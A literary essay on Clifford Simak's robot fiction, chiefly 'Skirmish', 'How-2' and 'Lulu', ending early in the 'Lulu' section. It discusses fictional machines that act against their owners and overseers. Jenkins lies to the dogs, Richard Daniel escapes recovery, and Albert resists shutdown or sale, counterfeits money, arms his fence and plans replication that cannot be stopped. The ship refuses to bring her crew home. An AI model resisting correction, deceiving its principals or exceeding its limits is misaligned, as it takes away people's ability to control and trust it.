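# Clifford D. Simak's stories of machines beyond human control: "Skirmish", "How-2" and "Lulu"

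## What were Simak's robots usually like?

Clifford D. Simak (1904–1988) was an American newspaperman from Millville, in rural Wisconsin, who wrote science fiction alongside his job for more than forty years. He worked for newspapers from 1929 to 1976, mostly at the *Minneapolis Star*. SF Encyclopedia's *Simak, Clifford D* counts more than 140 published stories, the first in *Wonder Stories* in December 1931. From 1938 he wrote steadily for *Astounding Science-Fiction*, whose editor, John W. Campbell, was then remaking the field. In 1950 he also began selling to a new magazine, *Galaxy Science Fiction*. According to Science Fiction Ruminations' *Exploration Log 4* (2024), a guide to six of his interviews, he had grown restless under Campbell by then, and he told Dave Truesdale in 1978 that *Galaxy* had been "a breath of new life" where nothing was out of bounds.

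Critics usually call Simak's work pastoral science fiction, which prizes rural life, neighbourliness and quiet. Linda Hall Library's *Clifford Simak* (2026) attributes the label to his characters, who tend to be simple country folk. But the entry in SF Encyclopedia says his Edens almost always depend on outside support from a superior civilization, urban or alien. Robots often do the housework in these Edens. Science Fiction Ruminations' *Exploration Log 16* (2026), which reprints a 1953 speech by Simak, objects to the pastoral label and asks for more scholarship and less "empty repetition of time-worn designators".

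It fits three of his stories from the 1950s poorly. In "Skirmish" (1950), alien machines set out to free the machines of Earth from their owners. In "How-2" (1954), a robot from a mail-order kit builds more robots and wins them legal rights. In "Lulu" (1957), a spaceship falls in love with its crew and will not take them home. In each story, people reach a point where they can no longer direct, stop or take back a machine, whether or not it means them harm. The robot in Simak's best-known book is a butler, so readers who come to these stories from that book may be surprised.

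### Jenkins

*City* (1952) is a book of linked stories, most of which *Astounding* had printed between 1944 and 1947. Dogs tell the stories to their pups long after people have gone, and dog scholars add notes on how much to believe. The robot Jenkins connects the stories. He first appears in "Huddling Place" as butler to the Websters, a family living on a country estate.

Humanity declines slowly and mostly by choice around Jenkins, according to Black Gate's *A World Gone to the Dogs*. People leave the cities for the country and grow unused to one another's company. One of the Websters gives dogs the power of speech, and robots serve as the dogs' hands. An explorer then returns from Jupiter and reports that a person converted into one of the native animals there lives in bliss, and most of the human race moves there to be converted. A few thousand stay behind in Geneva, where boredom drives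 most of them into artificial sleep. Jenkins remains to look after the dogs.

He is the model for Simak's benevolent robots, thinking machines with personalities that are kind and loyal to people and often more decent than humans. Black Gate's *Stories the Dogs Tell* describes them as "elegant, serene servants" with no noticeable debt to Isaac Asimov, whose stories about robots with built-in laws of conduct were appearing in *Astounding* in the same years.

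The robots' serenity has also drawn criticism. SF Encyclopedia describes Jenkins as an excellent portrait overall but calls his behaviour in the earlier stories "uncomfortably Stepin-Fetchit-like". Stepin Fetchit was the stage name of Lincoln Perry, a Black American film actor whom white audiences of the 1930s knew for playing a lazy, shuffling servant. The complaint is that Simak borrowed his loyal machine's manners from a racist stereotype. Kirkus Reviews made the same connection as a joke in a review of an anthology of robot stories, with the phrase "faithful robots down on the old plantation". The criticism is hard to dismiss because Simak's robots are quite often legal property. Simak had his own doubts about *City*, which he reread in the early 1970s before writing a last story for it. He told Truesdale and McGuire (1975), in *Classic Clifford D. Simak Interview*, that the writing was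 "somewhat crude, and juvenile" and that he had ached to redo it, but Jenkins's manners did not come up.

Jenkins does outgrow this role. According to Bob on Books' review of *City*, he goes "off program" and becomes a kind of god to the dogs, and in that position he takes drastic action. In "Aesop", a clash between one of the last wild humans and a creature from another dimension convinces him that people and dogs cannot share the Earth. He reads in the creature's mind how to cross between worlds and takes his human charges to another one, where the human race eventually dies out. Much later, ants that a bored mutant once started toward industry are covering the planet with a single enormous building. Jenkins goes to Geneva to ask a sleeping Webster what to do, and the Webster tells him to use poisoned bait. Jenkins knows the dogs would never accept mass killing, so he tells them that the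 Websters had no answer, and the dogs abandon the Earth.

Jenkins is gentle throughout, but he also moves people off their own planet for the good of another species and lies to that species about the only available way to keep its home. Nobody in the book can overrule him. Simak plainly wants readers to trust Jenkins with these decisions, and most probably do, but their only basis for that trust is his character.

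In the same book, the ants build tiny robots that bore into the skulls of full-sized ones and reprogram them as labourers. This puts the full-sized robots under the ants' control rather than freeing them.

### "All the Traps of Earth"

Jenkins never has to defy anyone, because his masters leave or fall asleep, but Richard Daniel does. He is the hero of "All the Traps of Earth", published in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in March 1960, and a favourite with people who like Simak's robots. Adventures Fantastic's *Simak's "All the Traps of Earth"* (2019) uses the story to argue for Simak's robots over Asimov's. CR's *Skirmish* (2014), a set of notes on the 1977 collection of that name, ranks the story among the best in the book.

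The robot Richard Daniel has served one family, the Barringtons, for six hundred years. The last of them has died, and he is drawing up the inventory of the estate. He lists the furniture, the silver and, at the end, himself. The entry is legally correct because he is chattel, or movable property.

With the Barrington family gone, Richard Daniel faces a law that requires a robot to lose its memories after a hundred years of service. In a passage that HomeEnglish reproduces, he works out the reason. No human lives much beyond a hundred, and the law spares owners the indignity of a servant who will outlive them by thousands of years. A robot is too valuable to junk at that age, so the law keeps the body in use and breaks up "the continuity of each robot's life". He blames human vanity, but he also reflects that humans are kind, if illogical, and that the Barringtons were kind to him for six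 centuries. They even gave him a double name, which few robots have, and he is proud of it.

The family loved him, but he was still an item on a list, and their affection protected him only while a Barrington was alive.

He runs away by hitching a ride on a starship, and travelling through hyperspace without protection changes him. Afterwards he can perceive what is wrong inside a thing, whether a ship's engine, another robot or a human body, and fix it by thought alone. He drifts from place to place, still legally missing property that the authorities want back. Eventually he reaches a frontier planet where the settlers badly need help, and he stays there as their doctor, servant, fellow colonist and friend. Near the end he decides that human beings are cleverer than they know, that they have built robots that can develop powers beyond any human's once they are let loose, and that those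 powers can do people good.

Richard Daniel, the most loyal of robots, is also a runaway. He breaks the law, evades recovery and acquires abilities that his makers neither planned nor understood, and nobody is left who could switch him off. The settlers get their doctor only because control failed. If the law had worked as intended, he would have kept serving, but the person inside him would have been erased.

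Simak arguably arranges the story in Richard Daniel's favor. Richard Daniel likes people, and he spent six hundred years in a kind household before anybody frightened him. Simak never considers what a robot with worse memories would do with the same power. Kirkus Reviews described the typical Simak hero as a "solitary, well-meaning person", man or robot, and these heroes have good intentions from the first page. Some of the old discomfort about servants also remains, because Richard Daniel becomes a servant again, among other things, when he is free to be anything. This time, though, he chooses the planet and the people, and he could leave.

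### "So Bright the Vision"

Some of Simak's clever machines are not persons. The novella "So Bright the Vision" first appeared in *Fantastic Universe* in August 1956, around the same time as "How-2" and "Lulu", though it is often dated 1968, the year of the Ace paperback collection named after it. In it Earth lives by exporting fiction to the rest of the galaxy, because no other species is able to make things up. Human authors no longer write the stories themselves but operate machines called yarners. The hero, Kemp Hart, is going broke because his yarner is out of date and he cannot afford a better one. A more successful friend is secretly ashamed of writing by hand. Present-day readers have compared the yarners to ChatGPT. Within Simak's own work, the comparison with Jenkins is more useful, because a yarner has no loyalty or wishes and never gets away from its owner, but the writers have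 become unable to do without it.

### What Simak said about his robots

Simak's robots were "surrogate humans". In the foreword to *Skirmish*, his 1977 collection of ten stories, he said he had written "in a quiet manner", with little violence and more interest in people than in events. "More often than not I have struck a hopeful note," he wrote. He avoided large-scale alien invasions, space wars and sagas of empire.

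He used that last phrase again in an interview at a Minneapolis convention in 1980, which Science Fiction Ruminations' *Exploration Log 9* (2025) summarises. People will make robots very much like themselves, he thought, though possibly with "no soul". He also said that people will make them as tools, even if the tools have names. Those two remarks do not sit easily together. A stand-in for a human being who is also a tool is close to being a slave, and Richard Daniel's trouble with the inventory comes from exactly that. (In the same conversation he named "Lulu" as one of his favourites, which the summary finds mysterious.)

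Simak was more bitter about *City*. Years later, in a statement Black Gate quotes, he said he wrote the series "in a revulsion against mass killing and as a protest against war". In the same statement, he used the phrase "the kindness and the courage" to describe the book's whole imagined world, which he called a kind of wish fulfilment. His publisher has used the phrase as though he had been explaining what robots could bring to the world. He went on to say that he had made the dogs and robots the sort of people he would like to live with, and that they had to be dogs or robots because people were not like that. He was judging human beings in the 1940s, and his statement is worth very little as a prediction about machines.

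Simak told the critic Paul Walker in a 1972 interview that there was nothing wrong with technology and that the blame for its misuse lay "in us, not in our machines". He objected to a commercial and industrial society that used technology for the wrong ends. He was responding to Walker's view that the machines in his stories were a menace to peace of mind. The exchange appears in Science Fiction Ruminations.

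Simak made all of these remarks in the 1970s or later, though, when he was in his late sixties or older, and they may not describe him as he was when he wrote "Skirmish" at forty-six. The evidence closest in time is his 1953 speech to library staff in Minneapolis. He told them that few writers still bothered with "strange and tricky machines", and he mentioned robot stories only as one of several fields that a single writer had opened and others had developed. He hoped that science fiction might help bring about "a realization of our problems and their dangers", but he did not list robots among the dangers.

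Even in the 1977 foreword, Simak allows for exceptions. He calls one of the ten stories, "Good Night, Mr. James", vicious, and jokes that this is why it is the only work of his that television adapted. The book also takes its title from "Skirmish", in which, according to CR, alien beings animate typewriters and sewing machines before an outright invasion.

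## What do the machines want in "Skirmish"?

"Skirmish" covers one day in the life of Joe Crane, a newspaperman, and stops just before a fight in his kitchen, without ever reaching an outright invasion. Readers have to use a few typed answers and a lot of guessing by Crane to work out what the machines want.

*Amazing Stories* printed "Skirmish" in December 1950 under the title *Bathe Your Bearings in Blood!* (Simak, 1950). The story is set slightly in the future, on October 18, 1952. According to the magazine's blurb, every machine on Earth has decided to revolt and has picked Crane as a guinea pig. The blurb is right about the guinea pig, but only a handful of machines do anything unusual, and the one injury in the story is a bite.

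### The newsroom

Crane's watch, which belonged to his father, has "served him faithfully" since he was eighteen, a phrase that would suit Jenkins. This morning the watch and his alarm clock at home are both an hour fast, so Crane is alone in the newsroom of the *Herald* at six o'clock.

Something shiny and rat-sized is squatting on the desk beside Crane's typewriter. It has no eyes or face, but he is sure it is staring at him. He throws a pastepot and hits it, then throws a heavy metal spike and misses. The thing runs into a supply cabinet, and Crane slams the door, which locks. When he sits down to work, his typewriter starts up by itself and warns him to keep out of this because he might get hurt.

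After the day staff arrive, a lathe operator named Smith telephones to say he met a sewing machine rolling by itself along a level street. He reached out to stop it, thinking it had got away from somebody, but it dodged him and went round the corner. The city editor, McKay, thinks this might make a humorous piece. Crane tries three openings, all more or less jokes, and tears up each one. Meanwhile, news comes by wire from Cambridge, Massachusetts, that Harvard's ten-ton electronic brain, the Mark III, has vanished overnight.

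When Crane gets back to his desk, the typewriter has written the sewing machine story for him. In its version, the sewing machine becomes aware of "its true identity" and goes for a walk, as a free agent is entitled to do. A human tries to return it to its "owner" (the quotation marks are the typewriter's), then calls a newspaper and so sets the whole city looking for it, although it has committed no crime. Crane thinks this reads like something from the *Daily Worker*, the American Communist newspaper. He picks up the typewriter, carries it past McKay and takes it home.

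### The typewriter's answers

Crane puts the typewriter on the kitchen table and questions it for hours by typing on its keys. It usually doesn't answer, but its replies provide nearly all of the story's direct evidence about what the machines want.

A free agent is a machine that acts for itself and not for an owner. The sewing machine was one, but the typewriter is "not quite" one. A machine becomes a free agent through awareness, which in this story means knowing itself as a being with its own interests. The typewriter has awareness because "They" helped it. "They" are machines from a far star who liberated the typewriter and will free all the machines on Earth because machines are "their kind".

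So nobody on Earth has made a mistake. "Skirmish" has no inventor who builds a machine badly or gives it a careless order, as stories about runaway machines often do. The typewriter worked properly until somebody else tampered with it. Crane still has some power over it, since he can carry it about and could smash it. When he picks up a length of pipe from his dismantled sink and says he ought to hit the typewriter with it, the typewriter types "Please don't", and he puts the pipe down. But he can't make it answer him or tell him whose side it is on.

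Crane asks when the typewriter will be a free agent, and it replies that it will be free when it completes its "assigned task". It won't say what the task is, or whether their conversation is part of it. Later it types that They made it free, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier "not quite". Perhaps it means that awareness came first and that full freedom has to be earned, which looks more like indenture than emancipation. The typewriter is also very junior, and its liberators haven't yet told it which star they come from.

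For now, then, the typewriter serves the aliens instead of people. The ants in *City* do something similar when they reprogram Jenkins's fellow robots, but they don't call it freedom. Simak leaves open whether the aliens will keep their promise. The sewing machine is some evidence that they do, since the typewriter says the sewing machine is already free, and it seems only to be going for a walk. But its walk also led to the phone call that reached Crane, so it may have been working for the aliens too.

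The typewriter tells Crane that it is not his friend, but doesn't answer when he asks whether it is his enemy. Crane types that if it isn't one it must be the other, and it doesn't answer that either. Nor does it say whether it is indifferent to him or to the human race. The silence understandably upsets Crane, but it doesn't show that the typewriter is his enemy.

It also tells him that they set his clocks ahead on purpose and that they chose him because he is "an average human being".

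### Crane's walk

Dorothy Graham, a secretary at the paper, calls to accuse Crane of a practical joke. A janitor called George got the cabinet open, cornered the thing inside and tried to catch it, but it bit him and escaped, so the metal rat was real. Crane asks the typewriter a few more questions and then goes for a long walk by the river, where he does most of his thinking in the story.

Crane begins by imagining that human explorers find a planet where machines dominate a humanlike people. The people work and think entirely for the machines' benefit, and the machines look after them only enough to keep them functioning. Crane supposes that the explorers would first teach these people that they were human and what that meant. They would "indoctrinate" them, in his word, with the belief that humans are greater than machines and that no human need work for a machine's good. The explorers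 could then take the people to another planet, or they could hand this planet over to them, with safeguards, and perhaps put the machines to work for them. The simplest option would be to destroy the machines.

Now, Crane tells himself, swap the words "machines" and "humans".

It's a good argument. Anyone who would cheer for the human explorers has to find a relevant difference between the two cases or grant that the aliens have a point. The most likely difference is that the people on the imaginary planet could already think and suffer before the explorers landed, whereas a sewing machine presumably had no interests until the aliens gave it some. If so, the aliens created the grievance they came to put right. Crane asks about this in the kitchen, where he types, "Or have you always been aware?" and gets no answer. In its news story, the typewriter writes that the sewing machine discovered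 its *true* identity, as if that had been there all along, but this is the typewriter's side of the case.

I doubt that the difference would settle the matter anyway.

 

Once a machine knows that it has an owner and objects, somebody has to answer the objection, however the machine came by it.

Crane doesn't pursue this. He moves on to tactics and asks why the aliens would let anybody know, since invaders ought to prefer surprise. He decides that they are prodding one ordinary specimen and watching what he does to find out what opposition to expect. The typewriter never mentions a test, but its remarks about the clocks and the average human being fit this idea well.

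Then Crane considers whom he could tell. The police would check him for drink and insanity and lock him up. The governor would brush him off politely. In Washington he would wait weeks for a hearing and come away with an FBI file, and the university's scientists would treat him as an interloper. He shudders at the thought of writing it up for the paper. People rationalize, he reflects, to keep their sanity. The aliens hardly need to hide, because his colleagues have already turned the rat into a joke and Smith has probably decided by now that he was drunk.

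### The siege

When he gets home after dark, the street looks as it did when he was a boy, with its elms, street lamps and smell of burning leaves, and he convinces himself that nothing can threaten this pattern of life. He then reads in the evening paper that the Harvard report was false. The brain was never missing, and nobody knows how the story got onto the wires of several news services at about the same time.

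Crane wonders whether this is an illusion or a cover-up, and says "Illusion" aloud. The typewriter contradicts him and adds that what he saw in the bushes wasn't a cat.

Simak never explains the two reports about Harvard's Mark III. The machine may have left and come back, the university may be lying, or the machines may have planted one of the reports. In most of these readings, someone other than the editors influences the news.

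The telephone is dead. Crane opens the front door, sees the yard full of the metal things, and bolts it again. He now thinks that he has failed the test by doing nothing, and that the aliens will kill him because he knows too much and then try someone else. He sees four ways in which the whole affair could end:

1. The machines exterminate humanity. People would have to fight them without machines of their own, and would probably lose.
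2. The roles reverse, and people serve machines. Crane expects this to last for ever, because slaves break free when their masters grow careless or outside help comes, and he expects neither.
3. The machines leave for another planet and people keep only simple tools, such as hammers, axes and levers. It would be a long time before anyone dared to build a machine again.
4. The aliens fail, or see that they are going to fail, and go away. Crane thinks that mechanical logic would stop them from paying too high a price.

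The first three reverse the explorers' options from his walk. The fourth is new and gives him something to do. If the aliens are weighing what they would lose by invading, one man can raise their estimate. He could shout for the neighbours, but they would come with guns and garden rakes and put on the kind of hysterical show that would encourage an invader. So he will behave like an outpost under attack, do as much damage as he can and fall back in good order. The things have made a hole in the front door and are lining up along the floor and running over the walls and ceiling. He picks up the pipe and says, "Well, gentlemen?" and the story ends there.

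### How much of this does Crane know?

The machines in "Skirmish" set Crane's clocks wrong, stare at him, type at him, surround his house and come in through the door. His phone also goes dead, and he concludes that they cut the line. Readers can easily take all this for an attack, because their only guide is Crane, who is intelligent but frightened. The machines are menacing, and the siege is hard to explain as a friendly visit. But the violence that Simak shows begins with Crane, who throws the pastepot before the rat has done anything except sit on a desk. The rat bites George only after he has cornered it and tried to grab it, and Smith's sewing machine just gets out of the way.

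Crane is wrong to believe that he gave the aliens no reaction. He attacked the first one within seconds of seeing it, and he threw the spike in what Simak calls "a sudden gush of hatred and revulsion". He also shut it in a cabinet and later threatened a typewriter with a pipe. If the aliens were collecting data on how an average human greets an unfamiliar machine, they had their first result from that first encounter. That may be why so many of them come to the house, though this is guesswork too.

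The typewriter's warnings are odder. At the start it tells Crane to keep out of it, and at the end it tells him about the bushes while he might still be able to run. Simak doesn't explain why. The warnings might be part of a test to see what Crane would do with them, or they could be the closest that a machine still under orders can come to goodwill.

Crane's worst guesses about the aliens could still all be right, and with his house full of them he has good reason to pick up a pipe. But extermination and slavery are only his guesses. The typewriter says that the machines want to be free, but it never says what they intend to do about people.

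### Is it against technology?

In *When the Fires Burn High and the Wind Is from the North*, a study of Simak's pastoral science fiction, Robert J. Ewald calls "Skirmish" an "untypical anti-technology story" and wonders why editors reprinted it so often. He reads Crane's last stand as the first skirmish in humanity's battle for freedom.

He is right that it's untypical. The machines have no affection for anybody, and the one with a voice tells its owner that they aren't friends. The mood of the last pages also supports his view, with one man in a homely kitchen and faceless metal things on the ceiling.

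The label "anti-technology" is harder to accept. A story against technology ought to suggest that people would be better off with less of it, but Crane regards the departure of the machines as a disaster that would leave humanity with "weak and empty hands". Even the street lamps on his own street comfort him. More importantly, Simak lets the machines make their case, first in the typewriter's news story and then in Crane's own reversal of the slave planet. Ewald's phrase about humanity's battle for freedom fits only Crane's point of view, since the machines speak of freedom before he does. If Simak is criticizing anything, it is probably ownership, or the human habit of hitting whatever looks strange, though he doesn't press either point very hard.

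SF Encyclopedia's *Machines* is more favorable to the story, listing it among several "memorable images of the revolt of the machines" from the 1940s and early 1950s. According to the entry, the Second World War and Hiroshima encouraged the idea in that period that machines had become too powerful for people to manage responsibly. This explanation fits "Skirmish" only loosely, because nobody in the story misuses a terrible weapon and, apart from the Harvard computer, the rebels are ordinary machines that a family might own for thirty years.

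The story is short and fits almost any anthology, which explains the reprints that puzzled Ewald. Groff Conklin reprinted it in *Science-Fiction Thinking Machines* in 1954 under the title "Skirmish", a word from Crane's closing thoughts that makes the affair sound like a small battle. Conklin placed it right after *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play about a robot uprising, and also included Asimov's "Robbie", about a robot nursemaid. Other editors chose it for *Penguin Science Fiction* and, less obviously, *A Chamber of Horrors*. According to a commenter on 45worlds, a collectors' database, advance notices for Simak's 1977 collection used the story's old title, *Bathe Your Bearings in Blood*, but the book came out as *Skirmish*.

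The story fits awkwardly with that collection's foreword, in which Simak says that he avoids large-scale alien invasions. In a passage reproduced on the quotations page *Clifford D. Simak*, he argues that a race able to cross deep space should have matured past any thought of "dominating another intelligent species". It would also have no economic need to do so, he says, since it must already have an energy source that doesn't depend on a planet's resources.

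Strictly, "Skirmish" doesn't break Simak's rule. The invasion hasn't happened yet, and the story shows only one house on one evening. As far as anyone can tell, the aliens don't want Earth's resources either. But his argument covers only aliens who come out of greed or a wish to dominate. These aliens have come because they think an intelligent species on Earth is already being dominated, and they want to stop it.

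## How does a robot kit get out of control in "How-2"?

In "How-2", a shipping clerk's mistake, a customer's silence about it and a court decision free the machines, without help from aliens. *Galaxy* printed the story in November 1954. *Robots* (Asimov, Greenberg and Waugh, 1989) reprinted it with a blurb about a man who only wanted "a pet robot rover".

### A country of hobbyists

The story takes place about two centuries after the forty-hour week. People work fifteen hours a week, and machines do much of the rest. Gordon Knight, an office clerk, doubts he could get himself fired by slacking, because whatever he left undone would get finished anyway.

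People in "How-2" fill their spare time with kits. One of Knight's colleagues has just filled his own tooth with the help of mirrors and hopes to work on his friends' teeth next. Other kits let customers take out their own tonsils or grow a fur coat, and the coat kit contains two mink and a ton of horse meat. Knight spent ten years building his house and has since added eight rooms. Simak was exaggerating a real fashion. By July 1957, Galaxy Science Fiction (1957) was carrying an advertisement for the GENIAC, a build-it-yourself computer kit with over 400 parts and a book on constructing "Electrical Brains At Home".

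Knight's neighbour Anson Lee takes no part in this. He is a lawyer who hardly practises and spends his days in a hammock with Proust and a jug of home-made cider. He tells Knight that nobody needs eight extra rooms, and that people make things to fill "an emptiness born of shorter working hours".

### One dog kit, paid in full

Knight orders a $250 kit for a dog that is part mechanical and part biological. The crate that arrives is too heavy, and by the fifth piece he knows he has a robot instead. Such robots sell for about ten thousand dollars, roughly what he earns in a year, but the invoice lists one dog kit, paid in full.

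Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, November 1954* (2021) explains that Knight doesn't have the heart to send the robot back once he has assembled it. Simak is harder on him, calling his decision dishonest while the robot is still a heap of parts and nobody's feelings are at stake. Knight tells himself he will just put it together and take it apart again. Then he tells himself he has to see it work, and he flips the switch.

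The robot gives its name as Albert and asks what there is to do. Knight worries that he has none of the attachments a robot needs for housework. Albert tells him to stop worrying and writes a list of steel, aluminium and copper wire for him to order. The next day a four-armed robot named Abe, which Albert has made from scrap around the house, is clipping the grass. Abe is surprised that Knight expected Albert to do such work himself. In the basement Albert is already building another robot, Alfred, and explains, "I'm reproducing." He says his makers put a "mother-urge" in him.

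This is probably Knight's best chance to stop. He can see that something is wrong, since no company would sell a robot that makes robots. But he works out that two robots a day would bring in six million dollars a year, and he gets drunk for the first time in almost twenty years.

Knight later finds a tag numbered X-190, which marks Albert as an experimental model. He guesses that How-2 Kits shelved Albert for commercial reasons, because a dozen Alberts would soon glut the market. Albert says his makers "got scared of me and shut me off". Both explanations could be true. The company's only precaution was to pack him away, and a shipping error sent him out anyway.

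In his introduction to the anthology he edited with colleagues, Asimov recalls that he began writing about robots as machines with "adequate safeguards" because he was tired of ones that were unrealistically wicked or noble. Simak mentions no such safeguards for Albert. By the time Knight finds the tag, Albert has filed off his serial numbers and replated himself so that nobody can identify him. Albert offers to swear that Knight built him.

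### Albert's family

Albert plans to start with fifty robots. They dredge the lake, terrace the hillsides, and build bridges, a pagoda and a minaret. Knight has dreamed for years of landscaping his hundred acres, and the robots do it in a few months.

Then the tax assessor arrives. He counts 38 robots, as well as he can with all of them moving, and values them at $190,000 as personal property. The federal tax office counts 52 and wants about $130,000 for capital gains, although Knight hasn't sold a single one. (Real tax offices generally wait for a sale.) Knight decides to sell some robots, and Albert is horrified:

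- They are his family, he says, and he has given all of them names beginning with A, like his own.
- He compares his bond with them to Knight's bond with his son.
- He promises to find the money some other way.

Albert also counterfeits money. He shows Knight two bales of tens, twenties and fifties, printed on paper that the robots wove, and sees nothing wrong with them because they match real bills. Knight orders him to burn the money, melt the plates and smash the press. Albert protests that the robots were only trying to help, but obeys.

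Albert takes orders, even ones he thinks foolish, but he refuses when obeying would mean losing his children or his life. How-2 Kits sends a man to inspect the robots, then sues for Albert and everything he has made. Knight knows Albert won't go. Albert expects the company to scrap him if it gets him back.

Albert's devotion to Knight seems real. Knight assembled him, let him work and wasn't afraid of him, and Albert is grateful. His devotion also gives him a good deal of power over Knight. After the counterfeiting, Knight is about to insist on selling a robot, but Albert has gone to so much trouble that Knight can't bring himself to say it and thanks him instead. By the time the sheriff serves the papers, Knight likes the robots and means to fight for them. He argues to Lee that the company would burn the blueprints and the principle might stay lost for a thousand years. He admits that the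 principle could turn out good or bad in the long run, but says this is true of any invention.

### Is law only logic?

Lee thinks the case is nearly hopeless. Albert can't testify, because a robot has no standing in court, and nobody would believe that Knight could have built him. Albert has spent the night thinking about the case and has built a lawyer robot. When he asks whether law isn't simply logic, Lee says it is supposed to be.

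Albert makes three dozen robots, linked by telepathy, and they read Lee's neglected law books at about ten seconds a page. *From Galaxy (1954)*, a post in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, treats this as an early description of a computerized online retrieval system, although it merges Knight and Lee into one lawyer. The robots also confer silently about how to use what they have read, and Lee, shut out in his own study, feels like "just a human they had to front for them".

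In court, Lee asks to keep the robots beside him as assistants. He argues that a machine has no prejudices or human emotions and deals only with facts and laws. The company's lawyers object that the suit will decide who owns these robots, so their client would be contributing to the case against itself. Lee replies that the company must first prove it owns them, which is the question at trial. The judge lets the robots stay because he finds no rule against robot assistants, since nobody had imagined that a rule would be needed.

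### Property or persons?

MPorcius (2018), in *Three stories by Clifford D. Simak*, found the trial too long, but Lee's strategy is neat. Lee agrees with every fact the company alleges, then argues that a robot can't be property, so nobody can steal one, and Knight has liberated Albert. He also accuses the company of breaking the monopoly laws by keeping Albert from the public.

The trial lasts six weeks. Lee argues that robots have free will because they can carry out a task and adjust to things nobody foresaw. This argument is weak because it shows only that robots are flexible. Nobody disputes that they can reason. The company denies that Albert reproduced when he made other robots, saying he merely did the job it built him for. Lee replies that Albert made them in his own image, loved them and named them after himself. When the company says that robots have no spiritual sense, Lee replies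 that atheists are still human.

The company also says that robots have no emotions, and Lee responds by citing Albert's love for his sons. He adds that if robots lack hatred and greed, so much the better. This conflicts with his opening speech, in which he argued that machines deserved a place in court because they had no emotions. His assistants also have more at stake in the verdict than anyone else in the room. Nobody on the other side seems to notice either point.

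The Treasury asks the court to declare robots property, because otherwise governments couldn't tax them as property. That explains why the Treasury wants this ruling, but it isn't evidence of what robots are. In Simak's *All the Traps of Earth*, robots are legally property, and Richard Daniel lists himself in the inventory as "antiquated but in good repair".

The judge finds for Knight. He formally limits his decision to that, but adds that if robots are not property, "they must be people", with the same rights and duties as humans. He hates this result. He fears he may be subverting the spirit of the law by following its letter, and he hopes a higher court will reverse him.

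The judge's inference is too quick, because many things that nobody can own aren't people. A court could have protected Albert from the scrapyard without giving every robot a vote. The judge doesn't consider any middle position, perhaps because neither side has offered one. He is unhappy even though the lawyer robots have matched the company on every citation, which suggests that law involves more than logic.

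### The fence

Albert has also prepared for a fight outside court. Knight flies home before the verdict and finds a twelve-foot steel fence around his land and a dozen rocket launchers on the lawn, all pointing at him. They don't fire, and he lands. Albert explains that the launchers are there in case a mob comes or the decision goes against the robots. Knight jokingly asks whether he means to fight to the death, and Albert gravely says yes.

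No robot in the story wants to hurt anyone, and Albert's preparations are purely defensive. But he has already decided to resist if the court rules against him. When Knight tells him that one bomb would finish them all, Albert says that dying would be better than going back. Knight thinks this is "a very human attitude", and he is right. It is also the story's best evidence of the robots' personhood, but the court never hears it.

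Albert also reveals that he has made six daughters, all of whom can reproduce, so stopping him would no longer be enough to stop the supply of robots. With all seven at work, he runs out of metal and buys more on Knight's credit.

Elsewhere, robots flee to the hills for fear of violence, and automatic systems in several industries strike for bargaining rights. Half a dozen governors put the militia on alert. A ruling for the company might well have started a war, so the judge's unhappy verdict may have been the safer one, though Simak doesn't say whether the judge considered this.

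### "Would he be allowed to?"

After the verdict, Knight owes no tax and the robots are "free agents", the phrase the typewriter used in "Skirmish". He goes to sit by the lake. The garden is as he dreamed it, or better, but he takes little pleasure in it. He looks at his empty hands and thinks of his model trains and the eight rooms. He wonders whether he could ever console himself with such things again and whether, if he could, he would "be allowed to".

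Albert meets Knight in the basement with a hug and tells him that the robots will stay and work for him, so he will never need to do another thing. They will open a law firm, with Lee's first name at the head of the sign. They will also take over How-2 Kits and go on selling its products, but already assembled, to save people the trouble. Knight whispers "Great" in reply. Albert means the change to the products as a kindness, but it would remove the only reason anyone had for buying them.

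Knight can no longer switch Albert off or sell him, and nobody can send Albert back, but Knight never much wanted to do any of that. He minds more that Albert now does everything Knight enjoys, and does it first and better. An early sign came the day after Knight switched Albert on, when Knight tried to go back to a half-built model locomotive and couldn't work up any enthusiasm.

MPorcius reads the ending as a world without work or challenge, and perhaps without purpose. Knight sees it that way, but his wife Grace sings in her studio throughout. The robots have taken over her housework but not her painting. Lee was content to do nothing even before Albert came. By Lee's reasoning in the hammock, Knight's hobbies were already a substitute for work that machines had taken away, and Albert has now taken the hobbies too. How great a loss that is depends on how much the eight rooms were worth,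 and Simak spends half the story making fun of them.

MPorcius also calls the robots "steadfastly loyal and even worshipful" of humans. "Loyal" is fair, but "worshipful" is harder to see when Albert calls Knight "Boss", pats him on the back and interrupts him whenever he tries to object.

### "With Folded Hands"

Black Gate calls the story light-hearted and humorous, and credits William Welch with the radio adaptation, which *X Minus One* broadcast on April 3, 1956. According to SF Encyclopedia's *X Minus One*, the series had begun its partnership with *Galaxy* only that February. Tangent Online's *X Minus One*, which introduces a recording of the episode, finds more serious themes beneath the humor. It treats taxation as the main one, although Lee tells Knight to worry more about the lawsuit. It also compares the story to Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947). In a remark labeled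 as personal commentary, it likens robots that insist on providing everything to an ever-expanding government.

The comparison with Williamson is a good one. In his story, robots called humanoids arrive in a small town with a single directive, to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over all the work and forbid anything risky. When people remain unhappy, the humanoids operate on their brains. Their inventor tries and fails to destroy the machine that controls them. Williamson wrote the story after Hiroshima, worried that inventions made with the best intentions might prove disastrous.

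Both men end up with nothing left to do, but for different reasons. The humanoids want nothing for themselves, and they smother people because they follow their one rule too well. Albert has a family and a future of his own to look after, and he cares for Knight as well. He is much easier to like. He also wins his freedom in open court with arguments that people accept, so there is no villainous takeover, and nobody in Knight's house tries to resist.

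Tangent Online also calls self-replicating robots "a Singularity topic". The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines advance themselves faster than people can follow. Albert fits this only partly, because he mostly makes more robots rather than cleverer ones, though he gives the lawyers far more memory than the rest. The supply of metal has limited him so far. At the end of the story, he plans to ask for an injunction to stop humans from wasting the steel, glass and copper that robots are made of, or the energy that keeps them alive.

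## Why does the ship in "Lulu" refuse to go home?

Albert is devoted to Gordon Knight but leaves him free to come and go. The spaceship in "Lulu" is just as devoted to the three men who travel inside her, and she plans never to let them see Earth again. *Galaxy* printed the story in June 1957. "The machine was a lulu," it begins, in the opening lines that Margins quotes. The word was slang for something remarkable, and the narrator thinks the crew's first mistake was to make a name of it. (The Armenian translation, Simak's *Սիրունիկը*, loses the pun and calls her something like "the pretty one".)

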